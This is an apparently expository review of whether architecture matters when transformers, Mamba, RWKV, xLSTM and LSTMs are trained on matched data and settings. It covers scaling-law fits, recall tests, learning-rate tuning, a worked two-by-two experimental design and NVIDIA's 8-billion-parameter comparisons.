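# Transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks trained on identical recipes

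## The claim, the architectures and what an identical recipe means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its makers choose an architecture, the fixed wiring of the network, and a recipe, which is everything else that goes into training: the texts and their order, the optimizer, the length of training, and the later rounds that turn the predictor into an assistant. Most large language models use the transformer architecture. Other architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, now match it on many tests. Several groups have trained transformers and these alternatives on the same texts with nearly the same settings to see what the architecture itself changes.

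James Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, gave the boldest answer, that a model's behaviour does not depend on its architecture at all. He wrote the blog post on 10 June 2023, after almost a year of training many generative models at OpenAI. As he varied their configurations, he noticed how similar the training runs were. Given the same dataset, he wrote, nearly every model with enough weights and training time "converges to the same point". In his examples from image generation, large enough convolutional diffusion models, which refine an image out of noise, produce the same pictures as generators built on transformers, and models that draw an image piece by piece produce the same pictures as diffusion models. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". On this view, the name "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset rather than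 a set of weights.

The post gives no measurements, such as losses or a count of runs, and no side-by-side images. It records an experienced practitioner's impression, which he extrapolates from image models to chat assistants. Two qualifications also make the claim harder to refute than it looks. First, it assumes "enough weights and training time", so a defender can attribute any observed difference to too little of either. Second, he says that everything besides the data is a means of delivering compute efficiently, so the claim allows some architectures to train more efficiently than others. A counterexample would therefore need to show a difference that persists however long training runs, and not just a network that reaches a given quality on a third fewer tokens.

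### Three readings of the claim

Training teaches the network to predict the next token. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The penalty at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 2.30 when p is 0.1, and zero when p is 1. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text. After each batch of text, the optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

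The claim that the dataset is the model could mean that two architectures trained on the same data reach the same loss. It could also mean that they have the same capabilities, and so pass and fail the same tests, or that they behave alike: they refuse the same requests, flatter the user as often, invent facts at the same rate and follow instructions equally well. Betker's conclusion is about behaviour, but his stated reason, that models approximate their datasets very closely, is closer to a claim about loss.

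The inference from loss to capability is weak because loss is an average. Suppose one token in a thousand requires looking up something earlier in the text, and one network gives these tokens a probability of 0.9 while another gives them 0.1. The loss on those tokens differs by 2.2, but the average loss differs by only 0.0022. That difference is too small to notice on a loss curve, even though the second network almost entirely fails at a basic skill.

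In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 networks of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens each. Two of his recurrent designs, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, had nearly identical loss curves once he had added the same small component to both. Both saw the same batches in the same order, and even the small bumps in their curves lined up. Their averages on 13 tests of knowledge and common sense were within 0.3 points of each other. These results fit the claim well. The recurrent networks also did about as well as transformers on these tests. At 8 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet without the added component averaged 68.0 and a plain transformer 66.9. But when he put a person's birth year into a passage and asked for it after 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time and the recurrent networks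 between 72% and 98%. At 2,000 tokens, no recurrent network got above 73%.

An assistant's behaviour comes largely from post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model on example answers, on human preferences or by reinforcement learning. Betker does not separate this stage from pretraining. If "dataset" includes the post-training examples, his claim implies that two architectures trained on the same material in both stages will refuse requests and fabricate answers in similar ways. Loss curves and scores on common-sense questions do not test this prediction. It could plausibly fail if, for example, one architecture has weaker recall, because a model can follow an instruction at the top of a long conversation only if it can still retrieve that instruction thousands of tokens later.

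### How the layers carry information forward

The networks in these comparisons share most of their parts but differ in the layer that moves information from one position in the text to another.

In a transformer that layer is attention. For each token t the layer computes three vectors: a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. It compares the current query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

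y_t = Σ_(i≤t) a_(t,i) v_i, where a_(t,i) is proportional to exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenging Quadratic Attention* that attention gives every token a direct path to every earlier one, but the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. Gu and Dao (2023) describe the trade-off in *Mamba* as one of compression. Attention does not compress the context, so it has to store all of it. A recurrent network is efficient because it compresses the context into a state of fixed size, but its performance is limited by how well that state captures the context.

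A linear recurrent layer keeps its state in a matrix S and updates it once per token:

S_t = S_(t−1) A_t + v_t k_tᵀ, y_t = S_t q_t

The product v_t k_tᵀ is a matrix that returns v_t when multiplied by k_t (if k_t has length one), so adding it to S stores the value under the key. Multiplying S by a query reads from the memory. The transition matrix A_t determines what happens to the older contents. The update is "linear" because it applies no non-linear function to the old state, which lets hardware process a long training text in parallel. Some papers transpose the state and put A_t on the left, which is equivalent.

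| Layer | Transition A_t | What happens to older contents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | I (the identity matrix) | Nothing fades |
| Mamba | A separate diagonal matrix for each row of S, with entries exp(Δ_t a) | Every entry fades at its own rate, which depends on the current token |
| Mamba-2 | α_t I | Everything fades by one common factor |
| RWKV-6 | diag(w_t) | Each column of S fades at its own rate |
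| RWKV-7 | diag(w_t) minus a rank-one matrix | Columns fade, and the contents along one direction shrink or disappear |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | Everything fades, and the old value under the current key makes room |

The common formula is slightly idealised. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, note that the original Mamba fits it only row by row. Its decay entries combine a learned negative number a with a step size Δ_t that the layer computes from the current token. The table of recurrences in *OSDN* (2026) shows other small departures. Gated DeltaNet scales the new value by β_t before writing it, and RWKV-6 gives the current token its own weight at read-out. The name RWKV also covers several designs, so a result about "RWKV" needs a version number. Gu and Dao group the first version with the recurrences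 whose decay doesn't depend on the text, whereas *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) gives the RWKV-7 transition as a diagonal matrix minus a rank-one term, which makes it much closer to Gated DeltaNet.

Suppose a text says that a door code is 7 and later that it is 3, and the layer uses the same unit-length key for both statements. In Mamba-2, the read-out for that key after the second statement is α_t times the old value plus the new one, a blend of 7 and 3. The layer can weaken the 7 by choosing a small α_t, but that weakens every other memory by the same factor. In Gated DeltaNet with α_t = 1 and β_t = 1, the term −k_t k_tᵀ subtracts exactly what the memory held under the key, so the read-out is the new value alone. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two mechanisms because fading clears the memory quickly and overwriting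 changes one item without affecting the rest. With either mechanism, the number of keys a matrix can hold without interference cannot exceed its dimension, so stored items begin to interfere with one another on longer texts.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one layer of a model in the 7-billion-parameter class that show how small that state is. Full attention over 32,000 tokens, with 32 heads, stores 268 million numbers, or 512 MiB. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores 30 matrices of 96 by 192, about 0.55 million numbers, or 1.05 MiB. The ratio is 485 to one, and it doubles when the text doubles, because only the attention layer's store grows. Transformers can also use less memory. Sharing keys and values among heads reduces the 512 MiB to 128, and a layer that also attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens needs 16. A hybrid mixes attention layers with recurrent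 ones, so only some of its layers need the larger store. The Olmo Hybrid model has one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers.

The choice of A_t can also make a task impossible. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent network of finite precision cannot compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) at arbitrary length if all its transition matrices have only real, non-negative eigenvalues. On a string of ones, the right answer flips at every step, but the state of such a network can only grow or converge. The theorem applies to standard Mamba and DeltaNet. When the researchers allowed negative eigenvalues, networks with diagonal transition matrices trained on strings of up to 40 symbols went from chance accuracy to a perfect score on strings of 40 to 256 symbols.

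Taken literally, "nothing else" is therefore false, because the unmodified design cannot learn to handle parity strings of every length, however many it trains on. It is much less clear that this limit affects performance on ordinary text. The same researchers pretrained modified networks of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which did about as well as the originals at general language modelling, though the modified DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better.

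### The scaling law

Loss falls as models grow and as they train on more text, so a comparison at a single size may just catch two architectures at different points on similar curves. Researchers deal with this by fitting a scaling law. Merrill and colleagues use the common form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (A, α and β are plain constants here and have nothing to do with the transition matrices above.) E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with infinite parameters and infinite data. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss due to limited training text. The coefficients A and B give the height of these penalties, the exponents α and β how quickly the penalties shrink.

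They shrink slowly. With α and β both fixed at 0.22, as in one of Merrill and colleagues' fits, doubling the training text cuts the data term by only 14%, and halving the term takes about 23 times as much text. For the same reason, a modest difference in B has a large effect on how much text a model needs. If one architecture's B is 10% lower and the other constants are equal, it reaches any given loss with about 38% fewer tokens.

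In the strict version of the loss reading, two architectures share all five constants in the formula. A more cautious version, closer to what Betker wrote, allows A and B to differ, since they are matters of efficiency, and requires only the floor E to be the same. That version is hard to test because E is a limit that no run reaches, so it has to be extrapolated from finite runs.

### What "identical" can mean

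A matched comparison changes the architecture and holds the recipe fixed as far as possible. It is easy to train two networks on the same texts, in the same order and with the same tokenizer. Their losses per token are comparable only if they share a tokenizer. Beyond that, the requirements for matching the recipe begin to conflict.

A Gated DeltaNet layer has more parameters than an attention layer of the same nominal size, so models built from them cannot match in both shape and parameter count. In their study of small models, Merrill and colleagues gave every architecture the same width and the same number of layers and heads, let the parameter counts differ, and compared the results at equal compute. For the large model in the same paper, they cut the heads from 32 to 30 and adjusted the head dimensions, which brought the hybrid to 7.0 billion parameters against the transformer's 6.8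 billion, at about the same training speed.

Equal token counts do not give equal compute either. Attention uses more compute per token as texts get longer and a recurrent layer does not, so the size of the mismatch depends on the length of the training texts. Allen-Zhu gave his recurrent networks longer texts than his transformers at the two smaller sizes, up to 16,384 tokens against 4,096. The total number of tokens was the same, but the recurrent networks took two to three times as many optimizer steps, on smaller batches. He argues that this favours the recurrent networks and so makes their poor recall stronger evidence against them. That seems right for recall, but the same advantage would be a reason for caution about any test on which the recurrent networks win.

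In their standard settings, gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 also differ in the size of their recurrent states, which are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, and in how they divide their parameters between the recurrent layer and the rest of the block. Allen-Zhu equalised both. For Mamba-2 this meant halving the depth and adding a component that the published design lacks, so he says that his findings about Mamba-2 hold for this variant. Isolating one mechanism more exactly necessarily makes the result less applicable to the model people use.

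Tuning is the most troublesome part of an identical recipe. It could mean using the same learning rate for both architectures, or spending the same effort to find each one's best learning rate, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about which is better. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a synthetic task in which a network reads a list of key-value pairs and must return the values for several of the keys. Over more than 3,000 runs, attention did well across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena, another alternative to attention, scored near zero at most rates but nearly perfectly within a narrow range, which the coarser search of an influential earlier study could miss. With a finer search, Mamba solved lists that had seemed beyond its memory, so part of the architecture's apparent limit was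 due to a badly chosen learning rate.

*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found a different pattern in its learning-rate sweeps, also on a recall task. Pure state-space models tolerated a surprisingly wide range of learning rates, while some hybrids made up mostly of state-space layers worked best only in a narrow band. Within the good range, between 0.0001 and 0.001, the ranking of the architectures hardly changed. Both studies used small networks on artificial tasks, so it would be rash to assume either pattern holds for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both support the conclusion that nobody can tell in advance which architecture a borrowed learning rate will hurt.

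The problem persists at large scale. Allen-Zhu trained every configuration at the two or three best learning rates from a wider search, and his plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than the one NVIDIA reported for the same data and budget. That gap is larger than most of the differences between architectures in his tables, so a weak baseline can make a new architecture look better by that much when it is not. It also matters which architecture the hyperparameters were originally chosen for. Merrill and colleagues aimed to keep the hyperparameters of Olmo 3, a transformer, when they trained its hybrid counterpart. If those settings suit transformers better, a win for the hybrid is reliable and probably understated, but a loss would have been hard to interpret.

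Even a comparison of well-matched architectures can mislead about which component caused the difference. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, Gated DeltaNet initially beat gated linear attention at every size, by up to 1.1 points on the 13-test average. Much of that lead apparently came from better access to the last few words rather than from Gated DeltaNet's ability to overwrite memory, which had been the natural explanation. When he gave both networks extra "Canon" layers, which mix each token with the three before it and account for under 0.2% of the parameters, the lead on the average almost disappeared. Gated DeltaNet stayed a point ahead on one broad knowledge test at 8 billion parameters.

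### A two-by-two experiment

An experimenter has to vary both the data and the architecture to measure how much each contributes to a behaviour. The smallest design for this has two architectures and two datasets, with several seeds in each cell. A seed is the random number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its data. The figures below are invented percentages of harmful requests that a model refuses, with three seeds per cell.

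| Invented figures | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 60, 62, 64 (mean 62) | 80, 82, 84 (mean 82) |
| Recurrent network | 57, 59, 61 (mean 59) | 69, 71, 73 (mean 71) |

Moving from dataset X to dataset Y raises refusals by 20 points in the transformer and by 12 in the recurrent network. The data effect is the average of these increases, 16 points. The transformer refuses 3 points more than the recurrent network on X and 11 points more on Y, so the architecture effect averages 7 points. The interaction is the difference between the two increases, 20 − 12 = 8 points, and measures how much the effect of the data depends on the architecture.

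These effects have to be judged against seed noise, which has a standard deviation of 2 points within each cell. With three seeds per cell, the standard error is about 1.2 points for the data effect and the architecture effect and 2.3 for the interaction, so all three are too large to be plausibly explained by seed noise. With one seed per cell, the standard error of the interaction would be 4 points, and the experimenter would have no repeated runs from which to estimate it.

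The gap between architectures is 11 points on dataset Y, but on dataset X it is 3 points with a standard error of 1.6. An experimenter who had used only X might well have reported that architecture makes no difference.

Betker's claim predicts that the two rows agree within seed noise on every dataset. A data effect larger than the architecture effect is not enough to establish it. The relative size of the two effects also depends partly on which datasets the experimenter chooses, since two very different datasets can produce a very large data effect.

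Seed noise hid most architectural differences in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), an earlier part of the same series. Models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens varied from seed to seed by up to 4% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, by up to 3% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and by 1 to 3% on other tests. When Allen-Zhu later trained on better data and at least ten times as many tokens, the gain from Canon layers, which the earlier experiment had been too insensitive to detect, appeared in every matched pair of transformers.

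Measuring sensitivity is expensive. Allen-Zhu estimates that training one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. At that price, the twelve runs in the invented table would cost about $1.2 million, before any search for learning rates. He swept learning rates instead of repeating seeds, and he used one data mix throughout. Merrill and colleagues also trained all the architectures in their scaling study on one mix. Experiments like these fill only one column of the table, so they can reveal an architecture effect on that dataset but not whether another dataset would enlarge, shrink or reverse it.

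## Scaling curves of small models: LSTM, RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM against transformers

### LSTMs fall behind later in the text

Before transformers, the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It keeps its memory in a vector and uses learned gates to control what is stored and erased. Training it is slow because it processes each text one token at a time. By 2020 transformers had overtaken it on most language tasks, but it was less clear how the gap depended on model size and text length.

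Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Both processed the text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less well. This is roughly what one would expect if the difference lies in memory, since a network predicting the tenth token has only nine earlier tokens to use.

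The equality on early tokens needs careful interpretation. The same team found that modest transformers trained on only eight tokens at a time could beat the team's largest 1,024-token models on the very first tokens, because all of the smaller models' capacity went to predicting early tokens. An LSTM that makes little use of distant text may get a similar benefit.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. In their fits, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, so making up a 3% deficit takes about 50% more parameters. Results like this nevertheless encouraged the view that architecture matters little compared with scale. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between seeds at about 0.02 in loss, which is a useful yardstick for the comparisons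 below.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later measured how the LSTM's disadvantage changes with scale. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rates of both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. They estimate that it would need about 77 times as much at the compute budgets of 2017.

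They also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later improvements to the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern transformer's. So the later improvements saved a roughly constant share of compute, while the move from LSTM to transformer apparently changed the slope of the scaling curve.

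If that is right, it counts against even the cautious version of Betker's claim, which allows architectures to differ in efficiency. An LSTM might still reach the transformer's loss, but it would need a larger and larger multiple of the transformer's training. We can't tell from the experiment whether the two curves would eventually meet, because Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the same irreducible loss, 1.9, from both before fitting them. The models were also tiny, and the LSTMs had a single layer (two layers did worse). Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a more extensive search for settings could improve the LSTM's slope.

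### Mamba and two transformer baselines

Over the next few years, researchers designed recurrent and state-space networks that can process a training text in parallel. When Gu and Dao introduced Mamba in December 2023, they wrote that such networks still had not performed as well as attention on language. They attributed this to earlier state-space models using the same update rule for every token, which kept them from retaining information selectively, so they made Mamba's update depend on the token.

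Mamba was tested on the Pile, a large public collection of text, at four sizes copied from OpenAI's GPT-3. The models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5, 7, 15 and 26 billion tokens respectively, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Two Mamba blocks replaced each transformer layer's attention and feed-forward parts, which kept the parameter counts about equal.

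This experiment is most useful because it had two transformer baselines. One followed GPT-3, and the other, "Transformer++", adopted changes from Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA: rotary position encodings, a gated feed-forward layer, a simpler normalisation, no bias terms and a peak learning rate five times as high. Mamba matched Transformer++, and both outperformed the GPT-3 transformer. Gu and Dao call Mamba the first attention-free model to match Transformer++, and they describe the match as especially good when the training sequences grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

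Compared only with the older baseline, Mamba would have looked like a clear improvement on transformers, but it looks tied with the newer one. The gap between the two transformers was larger than the gap between Mamba and the better one. This is not purely an effect of the recipe, since rotary encodings and gated feed-forward layers are part of the architecture. But a test with Hyena, a convolutional alternative to attention, also suggests that the recipe matters. Hyena improved greatly with the newer recipe, which again included the change of normalisation and the removal of biases. Replacing its convolution with one from a state-space model made no real difference.

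Gu and Dao did not train all the models with the same recipe. They used the newer recipe for Mamba, Transformer++, RetNet (a form of linear attention with a fixed decay rate) and H3++ (an improved state-space model). They trained Hyena with GPT-3's recipe, and RWKV with as much of its own developers' recipe as they could use. Hyena's poor showing in the main comparison is therefore partly a result of its training settings.

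The comparison at 8,192 tokens also lacks full results for RWKV and RetNet, because their implementations ran out of memory or needed unrealistic amounts of compute. This is unfortunate because recurrent designs are most worth comparing with one another on long sequences.

The shared learning rates may also have held Mamba back. Gu and Dao set the rates for text by model size, without a separate search for each architecture. When they did search, in experiments on DNA sequences with much smaller models, Mamba's best rate was four times the transformer's and was the highest they tried. Whether the same holds for text is unclear, given how differently the architectures responded to learning rates in the synthetic recall tasks.

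In these runs, adding attention layers to Mamba lowered its loss only slightly. Yet Allen-Zhu's recurrent networks, at up to 8 billion parameters, were far worse than transformers at retrieving a single fact from a passage. At this scale and with sequences of 2,048 tokens, average loss apparently reflects little of that weakness.

### Pythia, RWKV and Mamba after 300 billion tokens

Gu and Dao then trained Mamba for longer and compared it with finished models from other groups. The closest matches were RWKV and Pythia, an open family of transformers, because both, like Mamba, were trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile with the same tokenizer. Mamba and Pythia trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and RWKV on sequences of 1,024. The other models in the comparison, such as OPT and GPT-Neo, used different tokenizers, so their losses per token are not comparable.

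Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the table gives both. The last column averages six tests of common sense and word prediction.

| Model | Architecture | Pile perplexity | Loss | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Transformer | 7.51 | 2.02 | 55.2% |
| RWKV-1.5B | Recurrent | 7.70 | 2.04 | 54.3% |
| Mamba-1.4B | State-space | 6.80 | 1.92 | 59.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 6.73 | 1.91 | 59.1% |
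| RWKV-3B | Recurrent | 7.00 | 1.95 | 59.6% |
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 6.22 | 1.83 | 63.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Transformer | 6.51 | 1.87 | 61.7% |
| RWKV-7.4B | Recurrent | 6.31 | 1.84 | 62.5% |

These figures are the basis for the claim that Mamba matches transformers twice its size. Mamba-1.4B is about level with Pythia-2.8B, and Mamba-2.8B is ahead of Pythia-6.9B. These gaps suggest that the dataset alone does not determine the outcome. At 1.4 billion parameters, Mamba's loss is 0.10 lower than Pythia's, about five times the seed variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated on their own data.

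But the three families share only their training data. Three groups trained them, each with its own settings, and Pythia is a different transformer from Transformer++. In the scaling runs, where Mamba and Transformer++ had the same recipe, Mamba had no comparable lead at 1.3 billion parameters. Much of the 0.10 difference therefore probably comes from how Pythia was built and trained, rather than from attention itself. This is uncertain because the scaling runs stopped at 26 billion tokens, and a real advantage for Mamba might have emerged by 300 billion.

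The comparison of RWKV with Pythia is even less decisive. Pythia has the lower loss at the two smaller sizes, and RWKV has the lower loss at the largest, where it also has 7% more parameters. The differences in loss are 0.02 to 0.04, not much more than the variation between seeds. At around 3 billion parameters, RWKV has the higher loss but a slightly higher test average.

The RWKV in this table is RWKV-4, the first widely used version. Its update rule differs so much from RWKV-7's that the Pile results are poor evidence about how RWKV-7 would compare with a transformer.

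### xLSTM and the cost of attention

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim for recurrent networks than earlier work did, arguing that xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, beats transformers at every compute budget they tried. xLSTM replaces the LSTM's vector memory with a matrix. Its layers compute queries, keys and values much as attention does, but store information from the input in a fixed-size state controlled by gates.

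The study included 672 training runs, 292 with a Llama-2-style transformer and 380 with xLSTM. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Both architectures used the same filtered web text, tokenizer, optimizer and learning-rate schedule shape, with sequences of 8,192 tokens unless the experiment varied the length. In part of the study, the researchers chose learning rates and batch sizes separately for the two families. In the rest, they tuned learning rates at selected sizes.

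Beck and colleagues calculated the full compute, including what is needed to compare each token with all the earlier ones. The usual estimate, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, leaves those comparisons out. That was reasonable for Kaplan and colleagues, who used short sequences. By their formula, the comparisons increase the compute per token by a fraction n/(12d), where n is the sequence length and d the width of the network. For a network 2,048 wide, the increase is 4% at 1,024 tokens, 33% at 8,192 and 67% at 16,384. The usual estimate would therefore have left out the main difference between the two architectures.

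By that measure, xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, across almost five orders of magnitude. To see why, the researchers trained models of different sizes on a fixed budget, with larger models seeing fewer tokens, and found which size had the lowest loss. The best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer and had trained on a similar number of tokens. Plotted against model size, the losses of the best models from both architectures fell close to a single line.

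This result seems to support the idea that the dataset is the model. It suggests that a well-proportioned transformer and a well-proportioned xLSTM of the same size have about the same loss, and that xLSTM reaches a lower loss at a given compute budget because its layers need less compute, which allows a bigger network. Beck and colleagues themselves offer this as a heuristic explanation, and it is very close to Betker's view of architecture as a way to deliver compute efficiently. Fichtl and colleagues relay a similar report from the developers of MiniMax-01, who found that a less compute-intensive form of attention allowed more parameters and tokens at a fixed budget, and so a lower loss.

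The researchers repeated the experiment with context lengths of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. As the context grew, the best transformer for a given compute budget became much smaller and trained on fewer tokens, because attention used more of the budget. The best xLSTM stayed about the same size. xLSTM was ahead at all three context lengths, and its lead was largest at the longest.

The fitted slopes are less favourable to xLSTM than the headline result. Beck and colleagues fitted the simple power law L = λC^(−η) at several fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, where L is loss, C is compute, and a larger η means loss falls faster as compute increases.

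| Tokens per parameter | xLSTM η | Transformer η | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| 44 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| 220 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| 550 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.002 |

The researchers emphasise that the exponents stay nearly constant down each column, which means that small xLSTM models keep improving when trained on far more data than is optimal for compute. But the transformer's exponent is slightly higher in every row. A difference of 0.002 narrows the gap by about 0.5% of the loss for each tenfold increase in compute. That is tiny, and the table has no error bars, so predicting a crossover would be unwise. The narrowing would make sense, however, if the saving from layers that use less compute shrinks as networks get wider. By the formula above, attention's extra compute at 8,192 tokens falls from 33% to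 17% when the width doubles from 2,048 to 4,096.

The old LSTM's disadvantage against transformers grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within a set of very small models, whereas the newer recurrent design seems to have removed most of the difference in slope. The two studies used different data and mostly different compute ranges, so their exponents can't be compared directly.

The runs are not enough to determine whether the two architectures have the same irreducible loss. Beck and colleagues fitted a version of the scaling law with one extra exponent to 35 of the xLSTM runs. The estimated irreducible loss was about 1.07, 1.12 or 1.20, depending on a setting that controls how heavily the fit penalises outliers. That spread is larger than the gap between Mamba and Pythia at 1.4 billion parameters.

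An independent replication would also be useful, because several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code, and they derived the shared recipe from the one for their own 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. If that recipe favours either architecture, it is probably xLSTM. The transformer's best model size did grow with compute at almost exactly the rate an earlier study had found (an exponent of 0.575 against 0.571), but that doesn't guarantee that its loss was as low as possible. The study also used one data distribution and did not test capabilities, so it cannot show whether models on the shared line can do the same things.

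*Mamba-3* (2026) reports better results than earlier linear models, both alone and in hybrids with attention. One change is that its state transitions can take complex values. Gu and Dao had used real values by default in 2023 and guessed that complex ones would help with audio and video but not with text. A version of *Mamba-3* that processes several inputs and outputs at once models text better still but trains more slowly, so its advantage over a transformer would depend on whether the comparison matches tokens or training time.

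## NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens

Most runs in these scaling studies were small, and nearly all the results were loss values. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, state-space models and hybrids of about 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens and compared them on 35 tests. Most of the team worked at NVIDIA, but it also included Gu and Dao, who designed Mamba.

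### What NVIDIA held equal

The team trained the models in two rounds. The first used 1.1 trillion tokens and included a transformer, the original Mamba, Mamba-2 and a hybrid. The second used 3.5 trillion tokens and left out the original Mamba, which had taken almost three times as long to train as Mamba-2. In both rounds the data were 70% English, 15% other languages and 15% code.

Within a round, all models used the same data, tokenizer, batch size, learning-rate schedule and width, and trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The transformer had 8.53 billion parameters, Mamba-2 8.24 billion and the hybrid 8.66 billion. The team used the same learning rates for all models because its smaller experiments had suggested that similar settings suit both kinds of network. Some details differed. For example, the transformer had rotary position encodings and gated feed-forward layers, and the hybrid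 had neither.

The longer of the two training rounds also used a batch four times as large and a peak learning rate three times as high, so the extra text may not be the only reason scores changed between rounds. The team reports one score per model and does not estimate how much scores vary with the random seed.

The hybrid has 56 layers: 24 Mamba-2, 4 attention and 28 feed-forward. The transformer has 32 attention layers. To choose the hybrid's mix, the researchers trained 130-million-parameter networks with different shares of attention layers, and the loss was lowest when the share was about 8%. They found no arrangement significantly better than spaced-out attention layers, so they spread them evenly and put a Mamba-2 layer first. That layer processes the tokens in order, which gives the attention layers information about position without a separate encoding.

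### Standard tests

These are the scores after 3.5 trillion tokens, in per cent. The first row averages five tests of common sense and elementary science (WinoGrande, PIQA, HellaSwag and the two ARC sets).

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five common-sense tests | 68.1 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.0 | 44.2 | 42.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 35.5 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Natural Questions | 15.2 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
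| PubMedQA | 69.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| RACE | 39.5 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| SQuAD v2 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| MMLU, no examples | 45.7 | 47.3 | 51.5 |
| MMLU, five examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Average | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |

The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 tests, by 2.65 points on average. That average counts MMLU twice, and the lead is 2.4 points with only the five-example version. Some leads, such as 0.2 points on RACE, are smaller than the seed noise that Allen-Zhu measured in smaller models. Noise on each test separately could hardly explain a win on every test, but a learning rate that happened to suit the hybrid could. Allen-Zhu's more carefully tuned transformer beat its published counterpart by a similar margin.

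Comparing the hybrid with pure Mamba-2 is more informative about attention. The hybrid's four attention layers made no difference on the five common-sense tests, but they added 6.8 points on SQuAD, 4.9 on five-example MMLU and 2.0 on RACE, which all require the model to use text in the prompt. Pure Mamba-2 trailed the transformer only on these three scores. PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, is an exception to the pattern. Pure Mamba-2 did best there, by more than 5 points.

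### MMLU and the format of the question

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. In the usual version, the prompt gives five solved examples, then a question with options labelled A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it assigns the highest probability. After the 1.1-trillion-token round, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After the 3.5-trillion-token round, the gap shrank from 17 points to 1.4.

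In the longer run, the hybrid scored higher than pure Mamba-2 throughout. It trailed the transformer until about 1.5 trillion tokens, then finished 3.5 points ahead of it. The ranking can therefore depend on when training stops, since the hybrid was still behind the transformer at one trillion tokens.

Waleffe and colleagues changed the test's format for the first-round models to find out whether the state-space models lacked knowledge or had trouble with the test. The scores below are from prompts with five examples.

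| Options in the prompt? | What the model has to predict | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The letter | 46.3 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| Yes | The text of the answer | 46.6 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| No | The text of the answer | 39.2 | 39.3 | 38.2 |

The three models scored about equally well when the prompt left out the answer options, so they had apparently learned the same facts. Listing the options raised the transformer's score by about 7 points and lowered Mamba-2's by about 8. The researchers suggest that the state-space models could not combine their information about each option when answering.

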